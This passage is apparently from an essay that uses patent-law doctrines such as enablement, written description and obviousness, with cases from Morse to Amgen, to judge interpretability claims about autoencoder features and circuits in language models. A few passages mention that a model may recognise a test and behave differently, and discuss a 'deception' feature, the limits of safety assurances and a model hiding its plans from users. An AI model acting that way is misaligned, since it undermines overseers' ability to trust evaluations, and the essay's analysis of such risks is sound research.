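By this test, two autoencoders for the small model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features. Two for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Many unshared features had a clear meaning, so they were not just noise. An older design, ReLU, was more stable, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU autoencoders had found that they shared more than 90% of their features.

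The amount of training data also affects whether a reader can reproduce a finding. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B with a reference version trained on 500 million tokens. With one common design, an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reproduced the model's activity nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features matched the reference's. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched. A reader could therefore train an autoencoder that scores well on the usual tests and still not find the features a paper describes.

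This instability is less damaging than it looks if different autoencoders divide the same underlying activity in different ways. According to Ghosh and colleagues, a 2026 study by Gerasimov and others found that the unstable features carry little predictive information and fall into groups that reappear across seeds. The Dallas results are consistent with that finding, since a Texas group appeared with two kinds of transcoder and with ordinary neurons. Nobody seems to have tested how stable the features in Haiku's own transcoder are. For now, an instruction to "suppress the features that respond to Texas" is more likely to still work after retraining than one to suppress a particular numbered feature.

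### Depositing what words cannot reproduce

A similar problem arose in patent law with living things. An inventor can describe a useful microbe found in soil at length, but a reader who digs in the same field may never find it. In *In re Argoudelis* (1970), a US appeals court considered a patent application for antibiotics made by such a microbe. The inventors had placed a sample in a government collection, which would release it to the public once the patent issued. The court held that the sample and the written description together adequately disclosed the invention.

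The court in *In re Wands* later explained that inventors need to make a deposit if the public cannot readily get the starting materials, or if making the right cells from available materials would take undue experimentation. They don't need one if routine screening is enough. The hepatitis researchers had deposited one of their cell lines, but they won because readers could make other suitable antibodies themselves.

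In the United States, the collection must keep a deposited sample for at least 30 years, and for at least five years after the latest request for it. Under the Budapest Treaty of 1977, one deposit at a recognised institution counts in every member country. European rules let an applicant restrict access to samples to an independent expert until the patent is granted.

A trained transcoder is much like the soil microbe. The training method is public, but someone who follows it will probably get a different set of features. Depositing the transcoder would solve that problem, and a file is easier to store than a living culture. Researchers working on open models have little reason not to do this, and several research teams already publish their trained transcoders. The deposit should include the list of features in each group, because readers cannot tell from the transcoder alone how the authors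 grouped them.

The analogy is much weaker for the weights of a commercial model. An inventor can release a microbe without losing out to competitors, because the patent stops them from exploiting it. A company that released its weights would get no comparable right, and could not take them back if people misused them. A collection of the weights of many leading models would also be an obvious target for thieves.

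A trusted body could instead hold the weights and run experiments on request. A researcher would submit a prompt, a set of features and the strength of an intervention, and receive the model's output. This resembles the European rule on independent experts and overlaps with proposals for giving auditors confidential access. Outsiders could then repeat the California swap on Haiku without having its weights. They could explore freely only if the body also let them search for features, and exploring is how they would most likely find a rival explanation. Somebody would have to pay for the computing and maintain old software, and a company might reasonably want to refuse requests that could reveal how it trained the model.

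The reasoning in *Wands* suggests limiting such a scheme to the claims that need it. Researchers who say that some language models answer these questions in two steps can point readers to Gemma, where routine work will find the mechanism. A claim about Haiku in particular depends on material that readers cannot get or make, and patent law requires a deposit in that situation.

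## Reproducing a result without understanding it

A researcher who gained access to Haiku through a trusted body could repeat the California swap exactly without any idea why it works. This is a serious problem for applying enablement to interpretability. Enablement depends on whether a reader can make and use a thing, which may be the wrong ability to test, because people study the inside of a model largely to learn why it behaves as it does.

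### A tyre whose inventor may not have understood it

In 1896 Arthur Grant patented a solid rubber tyre for carriages. The rubber sat in a metal channel with sloping sides, and two wires running through the rubber held it there without cement. By the time the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Diamond Rubber Company of New York v. Consolidated Rubber Tire Company* (1911), the tyre was in almost universal use, and both sides agreed that it was useful but disagreed about why. The patent's owner said that a blow from the side made the tyre tip up slightly and then settle back into its channel, which cushioned the blow. Diamond Rubber, which used the same design, called this movement a myth and said that Grant had neither mentioned it in his specification nor known about it.

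Justice McKenna replied that an inventor may be "baldly empirical" and need not understand the scientific principles behind an invention, whether they are obvious or obscure. The inventor must describe the invention clearly enough for skilled people to put it into practice, without leaving them "a puzzle for invention or experiment to solve".

These remarks went further than the case required, as McKenna partly admitted. He found it hard to believe that Grant had not known how his own tyre worked, and the Court concluded that the tyre did tip as the patent's owner said. Grant's patent claims were also narrow. The owner conceded that they covered little more than the exact tyre in the drawings, and argued that any change of shape would stop the parts from working together.

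The Court had to consider why the tyre worked when it compared Grant's design with earlier ones. An English inventor, Frank Willoughby, had already patented tyres with similar wires and channels. In one of them, the sides of the channel leaned inwards and gripped the rubber, so the tyre could not move sideways as Grant's did. A carriage owner could ignore all this, but a judge who did not understand the principle could not have told an important difference in shape from a trivial one.

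Patent law also does not protect an explanation alone. In a 1931 decision about a high-vacuum tube, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a scientific explanation of a known method and device is not patentable. It also held that an earlier use of an invention can defeat a patent even if the earlier users did not know the science. Interpretability researchers mostly publish explanations of things that already exist, and patent law neither requires nor protects such explanations. Although courts have often judged instructions, they have had little reason to develop a test for explanations.

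### A clear patent claim to something impossible

Satius Holding sued Samsung over a patent on "a communications apparatus for transmitting electric or electromagnetic signals over air". A Blog About Intellectual Property Litigation and the District of Delaware (2024) describes how Samsung challenged the word "electric". Samsung's expert explained that any signal travelling through air has both an electric and a magnetic field, so a purely electric signal cannot travel through air. Satius did not directly contest this, but argued that a skilled person could still build the version that sends electromagnetic signals.

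Judge Burke refused to cross out the impossible half of the patent claim and held the claim indefinite, which means that it failed to state distinctly what the invention was. On 1 October 2026 the Federal Circuit held instead that a patent claim whose own words recite something impossible is definite but not enabled, and that the whole claim fails (Hooper, 2026, *After Satius, Patent Owners Should Audit Their Claims for the Impossible*).

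The appeal court's analysis seems better, because Samsung's expert could not have shown that the device was impossible without understanding what the words required. The result is still harsh, since "electric or electromagnetic" may have been a careless way to name one kind of signal, and both sides accepted that electromagnetic signals can travel through air. But if patent owners could drop the impossible part of a claim whenever someone challenged it, they would risk little by claiming too much.

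The same court had already been strict with Boston University over its patent on light-emitting diodes. According to Harness IP, experts on both sides agreed that nobody could use the patent's method to grow a single-crystal film directly on a material with no crystal structure, yet the patent claim covered doing so. The jury had not found the patent invalid, but the Federal Circuit reversed the outcome because the claim was not enabled. In an earlier case about fuses in computer chips, *EMI Group North America, Inc. v. Cypress Semiconductor Corporation* (2000), the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware let a jury's verdict stand because there was evidence that what the patents described was impossible.

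Grant did not have to say why his tyre worked. The reasoning in *Satius* suggests that if he had included the tipping movement in his patent claim and it had turned out to be impossible, he would have lost the patent even though the tyre ran well. Interpretability researchers usually take this risk, because they claim to know why a procedure works as well as that it works. For example, they may report that exchanging certain features changes the model's answer, then add that the model goes from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. That explanation could be false even if the exchange changes the answer every time.

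This partly answers the objection to borrowing enablement. A standard for interpretability can require that readers be able to test the reason as well as repeat the procedure, for example by predicting the result of a new swap before they run it. But the standard cannot guarantee that the reason is right. Méloux and colleagues found thousands of incompatible explanations of one tiny network that all passed the same tests, so even a skilled reader who ran those tests perfectly could not have used them to identify the right one.

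### Showing that the inventor had the invention

US patent law has a third test, called written description. The statute requires a description of the invention as well as instructions for making and using it, and the Federal Circuit treats these as separate requirements. According to Fed Circuit Blog's *Ariad Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Eli Lilly & Co*, the test is whether the application "reasonably conveys to those skilled in the art" that the inventor possessed what the patent claims. As Banner Witcoff notes, the judges admitted that the word "possession" had "never been very enlightening", and they said the answer must come from the specification alone.

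Enablement is about what readers can do, whereas written description is about what the inventor had already done or conceived. A chemist might publish a general method that any competent colleague could use to make a thousand compounds. If one of the compounds later turns out to cure a disease, the chemist enabled others to make it but may never have thought of it.

The inventors behind Ariad's patent were the first to identify a protein called NF-κB and to work out how it switches on genes in the immune response. According to CaseBriefsCo's *Ariad Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Eli Lilly And Company*, the protein normally sits inactive in the cell, bound to an inhibitor. When something such as a bacterial product stimulates the cell, the protein comes free, enters the nucleus and binds to particular genes.

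The patent claimed methods of reducing this protein's activity. The specification suggested three kinds of molecule that might do so but gave no example of a method that worked. A jury found the patent claims valid and infringed, according to Technology Law Source (2010). A Federal Circuit panel overturned the verdict on validity, and the full court agreed in *Ariad Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Eli Lilly and Co* (2010). The inventors knew why reducing the protein's activity should matter but had not shown that they possessed a way to do it. Grant, by contrast, certainly had a tyre but may not have had the theory.

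Some judges thought enablement was enough, and two of them dissented on that point. But the separate written description requirement has remained important. Helm and Murray (2026), in *Fed. Circ. In July*, write that the Federal Circuit has recently issued several opinions on how a patent's disclosure limits its claims, many of them about written description.

The same idea is useful in interpretability. Someone could write that language models probably have a circuit for detecting sarcasm, and that a skilled reader could find it with standard tools. A capable reader might then find the circuit, but the author would not have found anything. As readers and their tools improve, a vague suggestion passes a test of enablement more easily, so a journal would also need to ask what the authors had found when they published.

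### A useful feature that nobody can interpret

These cases involve four different achievements: grasping what someone claims, reproducing the result, having possessed it, and knowing why it holds. They are easy to confuse when one successful experiment seems to demonstrate all four.

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by raising or lowering the activity of a feature. In a hypothetical case, researchers working on an open model find a sparse autoencoder feature that none of them can interpret, because the texts that activate it have nothing obvious in common. When they double its activity, the model invents far fewer citations. They publish the autoencoder, the feature's number, the settings and the results on 500 prompts.

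| Achievement | Whose achievement it is | The steering case |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping what is claimed | The reader's | Yes. The reader knows what to change and what should happen |
| Repeating it | The reader's | Yes, with the open model and the published autoencoder |
| Having possessed it | The researchers' | Yes for this feature and these prompts, but not for such features in other models |
| Knowing why it holds | Anyone's | No |

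The researchers have found something useful, but it is at best half of a mechanistic explanation, because they do not know how the feature causes the change. This could matter in practice if, for example, the feature makes the model less likely to cite any source, including genuine ones. The researchers could easily check this by counting genuine citations, but only if they thought to do so. If they knew what the feature did, they would have a much better idea of which side effects to look for.

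Knowing why is also a matter of degree, and van Fraassen's theory would suggest that anyone who demands reasons has to specify which why-question they want answered. For the citations, it might be enough to know whether the feature tracks the model's uncertainty about a source or only the format of a reference.

### Whether control is enough

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much understanding they need. Neel Nanda argues for a pragmatic approach, in which researchers work on real models and judge progress by measured results, even if their understanding remains partial. Leo Gao defends the more ambitious aim of finding circuits that are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, because he expects deeper understanding to carry over better when models change.

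There is a good case for settling for control without understanding. To debug a model, people have to find the part responsible for a fault, change it, and confirm that they have not broken anything else. They can do all of this with a feature they cannot name. Similarly, aspirin helped patients for some 70 years before anyone knew how it relieved pain.

It is sometimes possible to be sure how a network will behave without understanding why. If the possible inputs form a small, exactly defined set, a computer can in principle prove that an altered network never produces a forbidden output on any of them. The proof might be unreadable and still justify complete confidence about that set. But it would not cover other inputs, and people can type anything into a chatbot. It would also require an exact definition of the forbidden output, which is much easier to write for a particular word than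 for "harmful advice".

Outside such a set, people have to judge whether untested inputs resemble the tested ones in the ways that matter, and reasons help most with this judgement. Somebody who knew how CLIP's neurons worked could have predicted its mistake over the labelled apple, which tests on ordinary photographs would have missed. Aspirin is a poor guide here because a language model, unlike a patient's body, may recognise a test and behave differently. Its good test results are therefore weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

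A defender of control can reply that a convincing but false explanation of a safety mechanism might persuade a company to test less, whereas a measurement alone gives people less to be wrong about. This is a strong reply to anyone who would accept an explanation in place of tests, but a much weaker one to someone who wants both, since the explanation can suggest what to test.

How much understanding is enough therefore depends on how people plan to use the result. A company could reasonably use the citation feature in a product if it watches for side effects and can switch the feature off. The same evidence would not justify telling a regulator that the model will never invent a source. That claim would need either a proof or a well-tested account of why the model invents sources, and probably extensive testing as well.

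### Real readers of documents written for a fictional one

All these legal tests use a hypothetical reader, so a patent can pass them without having taught anybody anything. Usually nobody tries the instructions before the patent is granted. Its closest readers are often examiners, judges and opposing lawyers, and the owner has good reason to write for them. Detailed instructions help honest readers, but if the patent claims include those details, rivals can avoid infringement by changing one of them.

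Commercial success is weak evidence that a patent taught its readers much. Diamond Rubber imitated Grant's tyre closely, and the Court treated this as a tribute to the invention. But the company could have bought a tyre and cut it open. Its success shows that skilled people could make the tyre, but not that they learned how from the patent.

A more direct approach is to ask people who read patents. The legal scholar Lisa Larrimore Ouellette surveyed researchers about their use of patents and found that many who looked to them for technical information learned something useful. This counts against the view that scientists ignore patents altogether, though learning something useful requires much less than being able to reproduce the invention. People who value patents may also be more likely to answer a survey about them. In the United States, knowing about a patent can increase the damages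 for infringing it, which gives engineers in industry a reason not to read patents.

Janet Freilich, another legal scholar, studied "prophetic" examples in patents, which describe experiments that inventors expect to work but have not performed. US law allows these examples, and Freilich found that scientists often cite them as though they reported real results. Defenders of the practice can reply that it lets inventors file early, before they can afford every experiment, and that drafters are supposed to write prophetic examples in the present tense and real ones in the past tense. The skilled person presumably knows this convention, but a working chemist may well not, and could waste months trying to reproduce a result that nobody obtained.

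Interpretability researchers could create the same confusion by writing that an intervention "works for other states" when they have tried only four other places. A journal could easily prevent this by requiring them to state which experiments they ran and which results they only expect.

Readers of these papers often depend on the document more than Grant's competitors did, because they cannot buy a private model and inspect its internals. A journal could therefore give the published materials to a researcher outside the team, ask them to reproduce the reported result, and record how long the work took and where it went wrong. The journal would still need a fictional skilled reader to decide which failures to count, but it would have evidence from someone who had tried.

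## How far a claim may reach beyond its examples

Lindsey and colleagues exchanged Texas for only two other US states, California and Georgia. A claim that the swap works for US states in general would cover 47 states they had not tried. Most readers would probably accept that claim, but few would accept that the swap works for any two concepts in the model. Both claims rest on the same two swaps, so something other than the number of examples must make the first more reasonable.

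Patent law has had to work out how far a claim may reach beyond its examples, because inventors often make a few things and then claim a whole class. The specification must enable the skilled person to make and use the entire class, a rule known as full-scope enablement. As the US Supreme Court wrote in *Amgen Inc. et al. v. Sanofi et al* (2023), "The more one claims, the more one must enable." Inventors need not describe every member of the class, but they must give readers some way to get from the examples to the rest.

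### The telegraph and the light bulb

The Court took the rule from older cases. In *O'Reilly v. Morse* (1854), it upheld seven of the eight claims in Samuel Morse's telegraph patent, which covered the equipment and systems he had designed. The eighth covered any use of electric current, "however developed", to print characters at a distance. The Court struck it down because Morse had not described how to make and use every such system. The Court remarked that if the claim were valid, Morse's specification would have needed only a statement that he had discovered that electromagnetism could do this.

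The *Incandescent Lamp* case (1895) is closer to the problem in interpretability. William Sawyer and Albon Man had made a lamp with a conductor of carbonised paper, and they claimed all carbonised "fibrous or textile material", though most fibrous materials did not work. Their lamp was defective and soon fell out of use. Thomas Edison then succeeded with bamboo, and Sawyer and Man accused him of infringing their patent. Edison had sent men around the world to collect bamboo, and a Japanese sample worked because its fibres ran more nearly parallel than those of other woods.

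The Court said the broad claim might have been acceptable if Sawyer and Man had disclosed a quality common to fibrous materials that made them especially suitable. They had found one material that more or less worked, noticed that it was fibrous, and assumed that other fibrous materials would work too. An interpretability researcher can easily make the same mistake, because the prompts in any set share many features, most of which have nothing to do with the mechanism.

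### Twenty-six antibodies and instructions for finding more

PCSK9 is a protein that breaks down the receptors that remove LDL ("bad") cholesterol from the blood. An antibody can protect the receptors by binding to PCSK9's "sweet spot", which is 15 of the protein's 692 amino acids. Amgen and Sanofi each developed a drug that works this way, using different antibodies, and in 2011 each obtained a patent on its own antibody, identified by its amino acid sequence. Those patents were not in dispute. In 2014 Amgen obtained two more patents, which claimed every antibody that binds to particular amino acids in the sweet spot and blocks PCSK9 from reaching the receptors, and then sued Sanofi.

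Amgen had disclosed the sequences of 26 such antibodies. Sanofi argued that the patent claims covered potentially millions more. For finding these, Amgen offered two methods:

- The "roadmap": generate a range of antibodies, test which ones bind to PCSK9, test which of those bind to the sweet spot, and test which of those block the protein.
- "Conservative substitution": take an antibody that works, replace some of its amino acids with similar ones, and test whether the new antibody works too.

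Both methods end with a test because scientists could not reliably predict from an antibody's sequence what it would do. They knew that changing a single amino acid could alter the antibody's function, but they often did not know how.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for a unanimous Court, called the methods "little more than two research assignments". The roadmap simply described the trial and error by which Amgen had found its own antibodies. He borrowed an example from law professors, who imagined a lock with 100 tumblers, each with 20 positions, giving about 10¹³⁰ possible combinations. An inventor finds 26 combinations that open the lock, claims all the others that do, and tells people to try combinations at random and write down the ones that work. People who follow this advice may find some that work, but they start each attempt knowing no more than the inventor did.

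The Court did not doubt that Amgen had enabled the 26 antibodies. It also agreed with Amgen that the test is not how long it would take to make every member of the class. But it objected that readers who wanted a 27th antibody could find it only by trial and error.

The lock analogy exaggerates the difficulty, as Gorsuch partly admitted. Amgen had found 26 antibodies by its own method, so another laboratory that followed the same roadmap would probably find some too. The hepatitis researchers in *Wands* had also relied on screening, and they won. This may be because they claimed a test that used a class of antibodies, whereas Amgen claimed the antibodies themselves. The Court did not discuss *Wands*, but a similar distinction decided a case about headaches three years later.

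### One antibody that was enough

CGRP is a protein that increases blood flow, which is associated with headache. Teva patented a method of treating headache with any humanised antibody that blocks CGRP. (Humanising a mouse antibody means converting it into a form that the human immune system will not reject.) The specification disclosed only one humanised antibody, now the active ingredient of Teva's drug Ajovy. It also described several mouse antibodies and known methods of humanising them. A jury found that Eli Lilly had infringed the patents and failed to prove them invalid. The trial judge then ruled the patents invalid for inadequate disclosure.

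The Federal Circuit's *Teva Pharmaceuticals International GmbH v. Eli Lilly and Company* (2026) reversed that ruling on 16 April. Judge Prost assumed, for the sake of argument, that making every antibody in the class would take undue experimentation. This did not matter, because Teva had claimed only the use of the antibodies for headache. The relevant research assignment was to find out which antibodies treat headache, and the specification had already stated that all of them do. For these claims, finding the remaining antibodies was "more akin to extra credit".

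Lilly was in a poor position to argue that readers knew too little about the antibodies, because it had earlier challenged Teva's separate patents on the antibodies themselves as obvious. In that dispute, which Lilly won, it argued that the prior art was "replete" with antibodies against CGRP and that humanising them was routine. The court then used those statements against it. The double effect that Burk and Lemley described therefore worked against a challenger this time, since a reader knowledgeable enough to find the antibodies obvious also needed less explanation of how to get them.

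The decision depends heavily on the premise that the whole class works. Lilly had to prove its case by clear and convincing evidence, and it did not dispute that a jury could reasonably find that a skilled person would have understood from the specification that the whole class works. The court therefore did not establish that every such antibody actually treats headache. In an earlier case, *Idenix*, a patent owner made a similar argument about a large class of compounds for treating hepatitis C. The evidence did not show that all of them worked, so readers would have had to screen many thousands of compounds, and the owner lost.

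Eli Lilly complained that the ruling "opens a truck-sized hole" in the law of disclosure and conflicts with *Amgen*, according to Law360's *Eli Lilly Urges Full Fed. Circ. To Scrap Teva's $177M IP Win*. Amgen and Sanofi, opponents in that 2023 case, jointly asked the full court to review the ruling, according to Law360's *Amgen, Sanofi Team Up To Urge En Banc Antibody IP Review*. The full court refused, but one judge dissented, saying the ruling "creates confusion" about what enablement requires of method claims, as Law360's *Eli Lilly Loses Full Fed. Circ. Bid To Nix Teva's $177M IP Win* reports.

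The critics have a point, since nobody can treat a patient with an antibody that nobody has made, and the statute requires a specification to enable people to "make and use" the invention. If headache is the main use for these antibodies, Teva may also have regained much of the control it lost when Lilly defeated its other patents. But that is mostly an objection to the size of the monopoly. The court's inference from one example to a class seems sound if its premise is true.

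### What the examples have in common

The number of examples would not have predicted how these cases ended. The table adds three more cases, which involve the related requirement of an adequate description. The Federal Circuit relied on two of them as precedents in Teva. AbbVie's patent failed despite having more than 300 examples, according to the law firm Cooley.

| Class in the patent claim | Examples disclosed | Link between the examples and the rest | Outcome |
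|---|---|---|---|
| Salts that keep a mixture suspended in water, used in tyre rubber (1963) | 4 | Any salt with that property could be used | Accepted |
| Steroids that pass through skin with the help of a solvent (1979) | 1 | Skilled readers would understand that any of them would work | Accepted |
| AbbVie's antibodies (2014) | More than 300 | No evidence that any of them resembled the rival's product | Rejected |
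| Amgen's antibodies against PCSK9 (2023) | 26 | Trial and error | Rejected |
| Humanised antibodies against CGRP, used for headache (2026) | 1, plus several from mice | Skilled readers would understand that all of them treat headache | Accepted |

In the cases that succeeded, the members of the class shared a property that a skilled person could rely on. Blocking CGRP is one such property. A laboratory can check whether an antibody does it without treating patients, and the link between CGRP and headache gives a reason to expect that the antibody will help. Amgen defined its class by the result it wanted, so the only way to tell whether an antibody belonged to the class was to test it for that result. Prost made a similar criticism of an older patent, which in effect claimed a method of doing something by using "something that does" it.

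An interpretability researcher who wants to generalise could therefore ask whether readers can recognise a new case before they look for the mechanism in it, and whether they have any reason to expect the mechanism there. The swap does fairly well by this standard if the claim covers only US states. Anyone can tell whether a place is a US state. The stronger injections used for places elsewhere are some evidence that the circuit treats US states alike, although two states are a small sample. It would be worth trying a third state at the same strength before claiming anything about all of them.

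### "The model plans ahead"

Lindsey and colleagues also studied how Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Before the model began the second line, features for possible rhyming words such as "rabbit" were already active. When the researchers suppressed or replaced those features, the model wrote a line with a different ending. This is good evidence of planning in those couplets.

"The model plans ahead" is a broad claim. It could mean that Haiku plans its rhymes, that it plans the ends of sentences in ordinary prose, or that it works out a strategy before it begins a long task. The second line of any couplet has to end with a rhyme, and a reader can check whether rhyming words are active at the end of the first line. This gives some reason to expect the same mechanism in other couplets. It is not conclusive, because the model could also write a couplet one word at a time and find a rhyme only at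 the end.

The evidence from couplets helps readers much less with a long task. They would not know which features to look for, where in the text to look, or what the plan would be about. They could only trace one example after another, as Amgen's readers had to test one antibody after another. Like Morse's eighth claim, a claim about planning in general covers a result however it is achieved. The researchers can reasonably suggest that planning is common, but their evidence supports a finding only about verse.

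### "This feature detects deception"

Suppose researchers find a feature in an open model and read the 26 texts that activate it most strongly. All 26 involve someone lying, so the researchers label the feature "deception". The texts probably share several other properties. They may all contain words such as "lie" and "secret", come from fiction, or describe a character who fears being caught. Any of these might activate the feature instead, just as something other than paper's fibres explained why it glowed.

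The researchers could test whether the feature tracks deception itself or only deception as a topic. They could compare its response to a truthful news report about a fraud, which contains the vocabulary of deception, with its response to a false statement in a dry financial report, which doesn't. If the feature responds to the news report and ignores the false statement, it tracks the topic and would make a poor lie detector.

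Even if the feature passes that test, the 26 texts don't show how often it misses a lie, because the researchers chose them for activating it. To estimate that, they would need to collect deceptive texts without looking at the feature and then count how many activate it. They would also need to decide whether the claim concerns lies the model reads about or lies it tells, since success in detecting the first kind is weak evidence about the second.

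A feature's role can also look different from one prompt to another. Someone who knew the central Texas landmarks feature only as part of the "say Austin" group might be surprised by what it does on a prompt about Texan lakes. Similarly, the false explanation of CLIP fit ordinary photographs but failed on labelled apples.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends that researchers specify the estimand (the exact quantity they are trying to measure), the interventions the claim covers, and the rival explanations the evidence cannot distinguish. The paper warns that without a precise target, even well-designed metrics can give good scores to structure that is not meaningfully different from a random baseline. For the deception feature, a suitable estimand might be the share of false answers to customers' questions on which the feature exceeds a given level.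 Another team could check this claim, which is much narrower than "detects deception".

### A mechanism in 12 prompts out of 50

Researchers can also generalise from randomly drawn cases without knowing what the cases have in common. Suppose a company has a large log of questions that need two steps of geographical reasoning, like the one about Dallas. Researchers draw 50 at random, trace each one, and find a two-step mechanism in 12. Their best estimate of the rate across the log is 24%.

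The Wilson interval, a standard way of showing the uncertainty in a proportion, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed proportion, n is the number of prompts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.24 and n = 50, this is about (0.278 ± 0.124)/1.077, which gives a range from 14% to 37%. An interval calculated in this way contains the true rate in roughly 95% of such samples.

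The result describes questions in that log, traced with that method. It doesn't justify the claim that "the model reasons in two steps", because the researchers found the mechanism in only 12 of the 50 questions. Nor does it show that the model does something else in the other 38, since the researchers may have missed the mechanism there. If 30 of those 38 graphs were unreadable, the mechanism could have been present in 12 to 42 of the 50 questions. Someone who counted only the 20 readable graphs would report a rate of 60%. The dispute over the frozen hepatitis cell lines was also about how to count cases whose results were unknown.

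Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This fraction measures how often the method helped them, and the examples they highlight are success cases. It doesn't follow that the published mechanisms operate in a quarter of prompts, or that the other three quarters work differently. The researchers also chose the prompts themselves, so a confidence interval calculated from them would not apply to the prompts that ordinary users write.

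A rate of 24% is useful, but readers can't tell from it which prompts have the mechanism. Sawyer and Man's customers would have had the same problem if they had known only that a quarter of fibrous materials worked. The researchers could look for something the 12 prompts share. If all 12 mention a US city and few of the others do, they could hypothesize that prompts about US cities have the mechanism. The pattern may be a coincidence, because anyone who compares 12 prompts in enough ways will find something they share, so the researchers should test the hypothesis on new prompts. If they found the mechanism in 29 of 30 new questions about US cities, the interval for that narrower class would run from about 83% to 99%. They could then make a stronger claim about fewer prompts, and readers would know where it applied.

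### Conjectures and promises

Scientists may object that none of this should restrict them. The US Supreme Court justified the rule in *Amgen* by the patent bargain, but a claim in a paper gives its authors no monopoly. If researchers conjecture that all language models plan their rhymes, others can test it the next day, and a bold conjecture gives them more to test than a cautious one. If everyone had treated the Dallas result as a fact about one prompt in one model, nobody would have had much reason to look for the same mechanism in Gemma and Llama.

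This is right about conjectures, and a journal that banned them would do more harm than good. Journals should only require authors to label them, because readers can easily mistake an expectation for a result, as scientists do with the prophetic examples in patents.

But people rely on safety claims before anyone has finished testing them. Suppose a company tells a regulator that it can release a model because the deception feature stays inactive in normal use. If the claim is too broad, the company may remove other safeguards, and the model's users will bear the consequences before a rival laboratory can refute it. The harm differs from that of an excessive monopoly, but in both cases it falls on other people when a claim covers more than the claimant has shown.

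Small samples give little support to such a claim. If the company checks 50 randomly drawn conversations and finds no deception, the upper end of the Wilson interval is still about 7%. To bring it down to 0.1%, the company would need about 3,800 conversations with no deception. Even then, the result would hold only for conversations like those in the sample.

*Amgen* would not forbid all safety claims, even though nobody can test every possible conversation. Inventors can identify a property that supports a claim to the whole class, or they can claim less. Amgen's patent on its own antibody was never at issue, and Amgen went wrong only in claiming all the others. The company making the safety claim could similarly limit it to the measured share of false answers that the feature catches in customer service, and keep its other safeguards for everything else.

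Warnings need much less evidence than assurances. One well-documented case of a model hiding its plan from its users would show that the model can do this, and researchers should not have to find out how often it happens before reporting it. A claim that the model never hides its plans covers every conversation anyone might have with it, so the claim needs either a reason that applies to all of them or much narrower wording.

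## Obviousness and what an explanation adds

Researchers can word a claim narrowly, support it well and still tell their readers nothing new. Suppose they traced a language model's response to "one, two, three" and reported that features for counting raise the probability of "four". The report might be true and easy to reproduce, but most people in the field would have guessed it. Patent law addresses this problem with its rule against obvious inventions. The equivalent test for interpretability is what a skilled reader could predict about a model without the explanation.

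### A plough clamp and an insecticide sprayer

The modern American test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Graham v. John Deere Co. of Kansas City* (1966). A court must:

1. determine what the prior art contained
2. find the differences between the prior art and the patent claim
3. settle the level of ordinary skill in the field
4. decide, against that background, whether the invention as a whole would have been obvious.

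The last step is a question of law, and the others are questions of fact. Courts may also consider objective indicators, such as whether the invention sold well, whether people had long needed it, and whether others had tried and failed to make it. The legal scholar Gregory Mandel complains in *A Nonobvious Comparison* that neither Congress nor the courts have ever defined "obvious", so a judge who has gathered all the facts still has no measure of how large the difference from the prior art must be.

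Graham's patent covered a spring clamp for ploughs that work in rocky soil. When the plough hits a rock, the clamp lets the shank swing upwards and then springs it back. Graham had already patented an earlier version, with the shank above a hinge plate. In the new version he put the shank below the plate, and his lawyers argued that this let the shank bend along its whole length and absorb more of the shock. The Court replied that a skilled person who knew that more bending would help "would immediately see that the thing to do was what Graham did".

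That reasoning assumes the skilled person knew that more bending would help, which was most of the answer. The Court did not ask whether ploughmakers knew this. It had a better argument, which was that an earlier clamp the patent examiner had never seen, the Glencoe, contained all the same elements and worked in the same way.

The Court decided a case about insecticide bottles in the same opinion. Manufacturers had long wanted a bottle with a built-in pump sprayer that would not leak in transit. Calmar, a sprayer maker, had tried to produce one without complete success. Baxter Scoggin of Cook Chemical perfected one by 1956, and it soon came into wide use. The lower courts upheld Scoggin's patent largely for those reasons, but the Supreme Court struck it down. Scoggin had narrowed his claims to small details of the cap and its seal to get the patent, and a 1953 patent on pouring spouts already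 showed a very similar seal. The Court held that failures before 1953 were irrelevant because the people who failed had not had that patent to learn from. The law presumes that the skilled person knows the earlier patent, so it did not matter that nobody had looked it up after 1953.

Other people's failure to make an invention is good evidence that it was not obvious only if those people had the same knowledge as the inventor and wanted the same result. Judges find such evidence attractive because they can assess it without understanding the technology. Sales are weaker evidence, since a product can sell well because of its price or advertising.

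### A sensor on a pedal

The Federal Circuit tried to make the test more predictable by holding that a combination of known elements was obvious only if the prior art, the nature of the problem or the skilled person's knowledge provided some teaching, suggestion or motivation to combine them. In *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex Inc.* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the Federal Circuit's rigid application of this rule.

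Some cars let short drivers move the accelerator pedal closer. When manufacturers began to control engines by computer, the pedal also needed an electronic sensor to report its position. Steven Engelgau patented an adjustable pedal with the sensor on a support that stays still when the driver moves the pedal. The main parts of this design already existed:

- Asano had patented an adjustable pedal whose pivot stayed in one place.
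- Smith had advised putting the sensor on a fixed part of the pedal assembly, so that its wires would not chafe.
- Chevrolet had built trucks with ready-made sensors attached to the pedal's support bracket.

Teleflex, which held the exclusive licence to Engelgau's patent, sued its rival KSR for adding a ready-made sensor to an adjustable pedal. The trial judge found the patent obvious. The Federal Circuit disagreed. Asano had designed his pedal to keep the force needed to press it constant, so in the court's view an engineer who wanted a simpler electronic pedal would have had no reason to start from Asano's.

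Justice Kennedy, writing for a unanimous Court, thought this made little sense. Familiar things often have uses beyond their original purpose, and an engineer can fit several patents together like a puzzle. The skilled person is "a person of ordinary creativity, not an automaton". If people know of a need and have a limited number of predictable ways to meet it, trying those ways may be ordinary work. But Kennedy agreed with the lower court that it can be important to identify a reason why a skilled person would have combined the particular elements of an invention, since nearly every invention combines things that people already knew.

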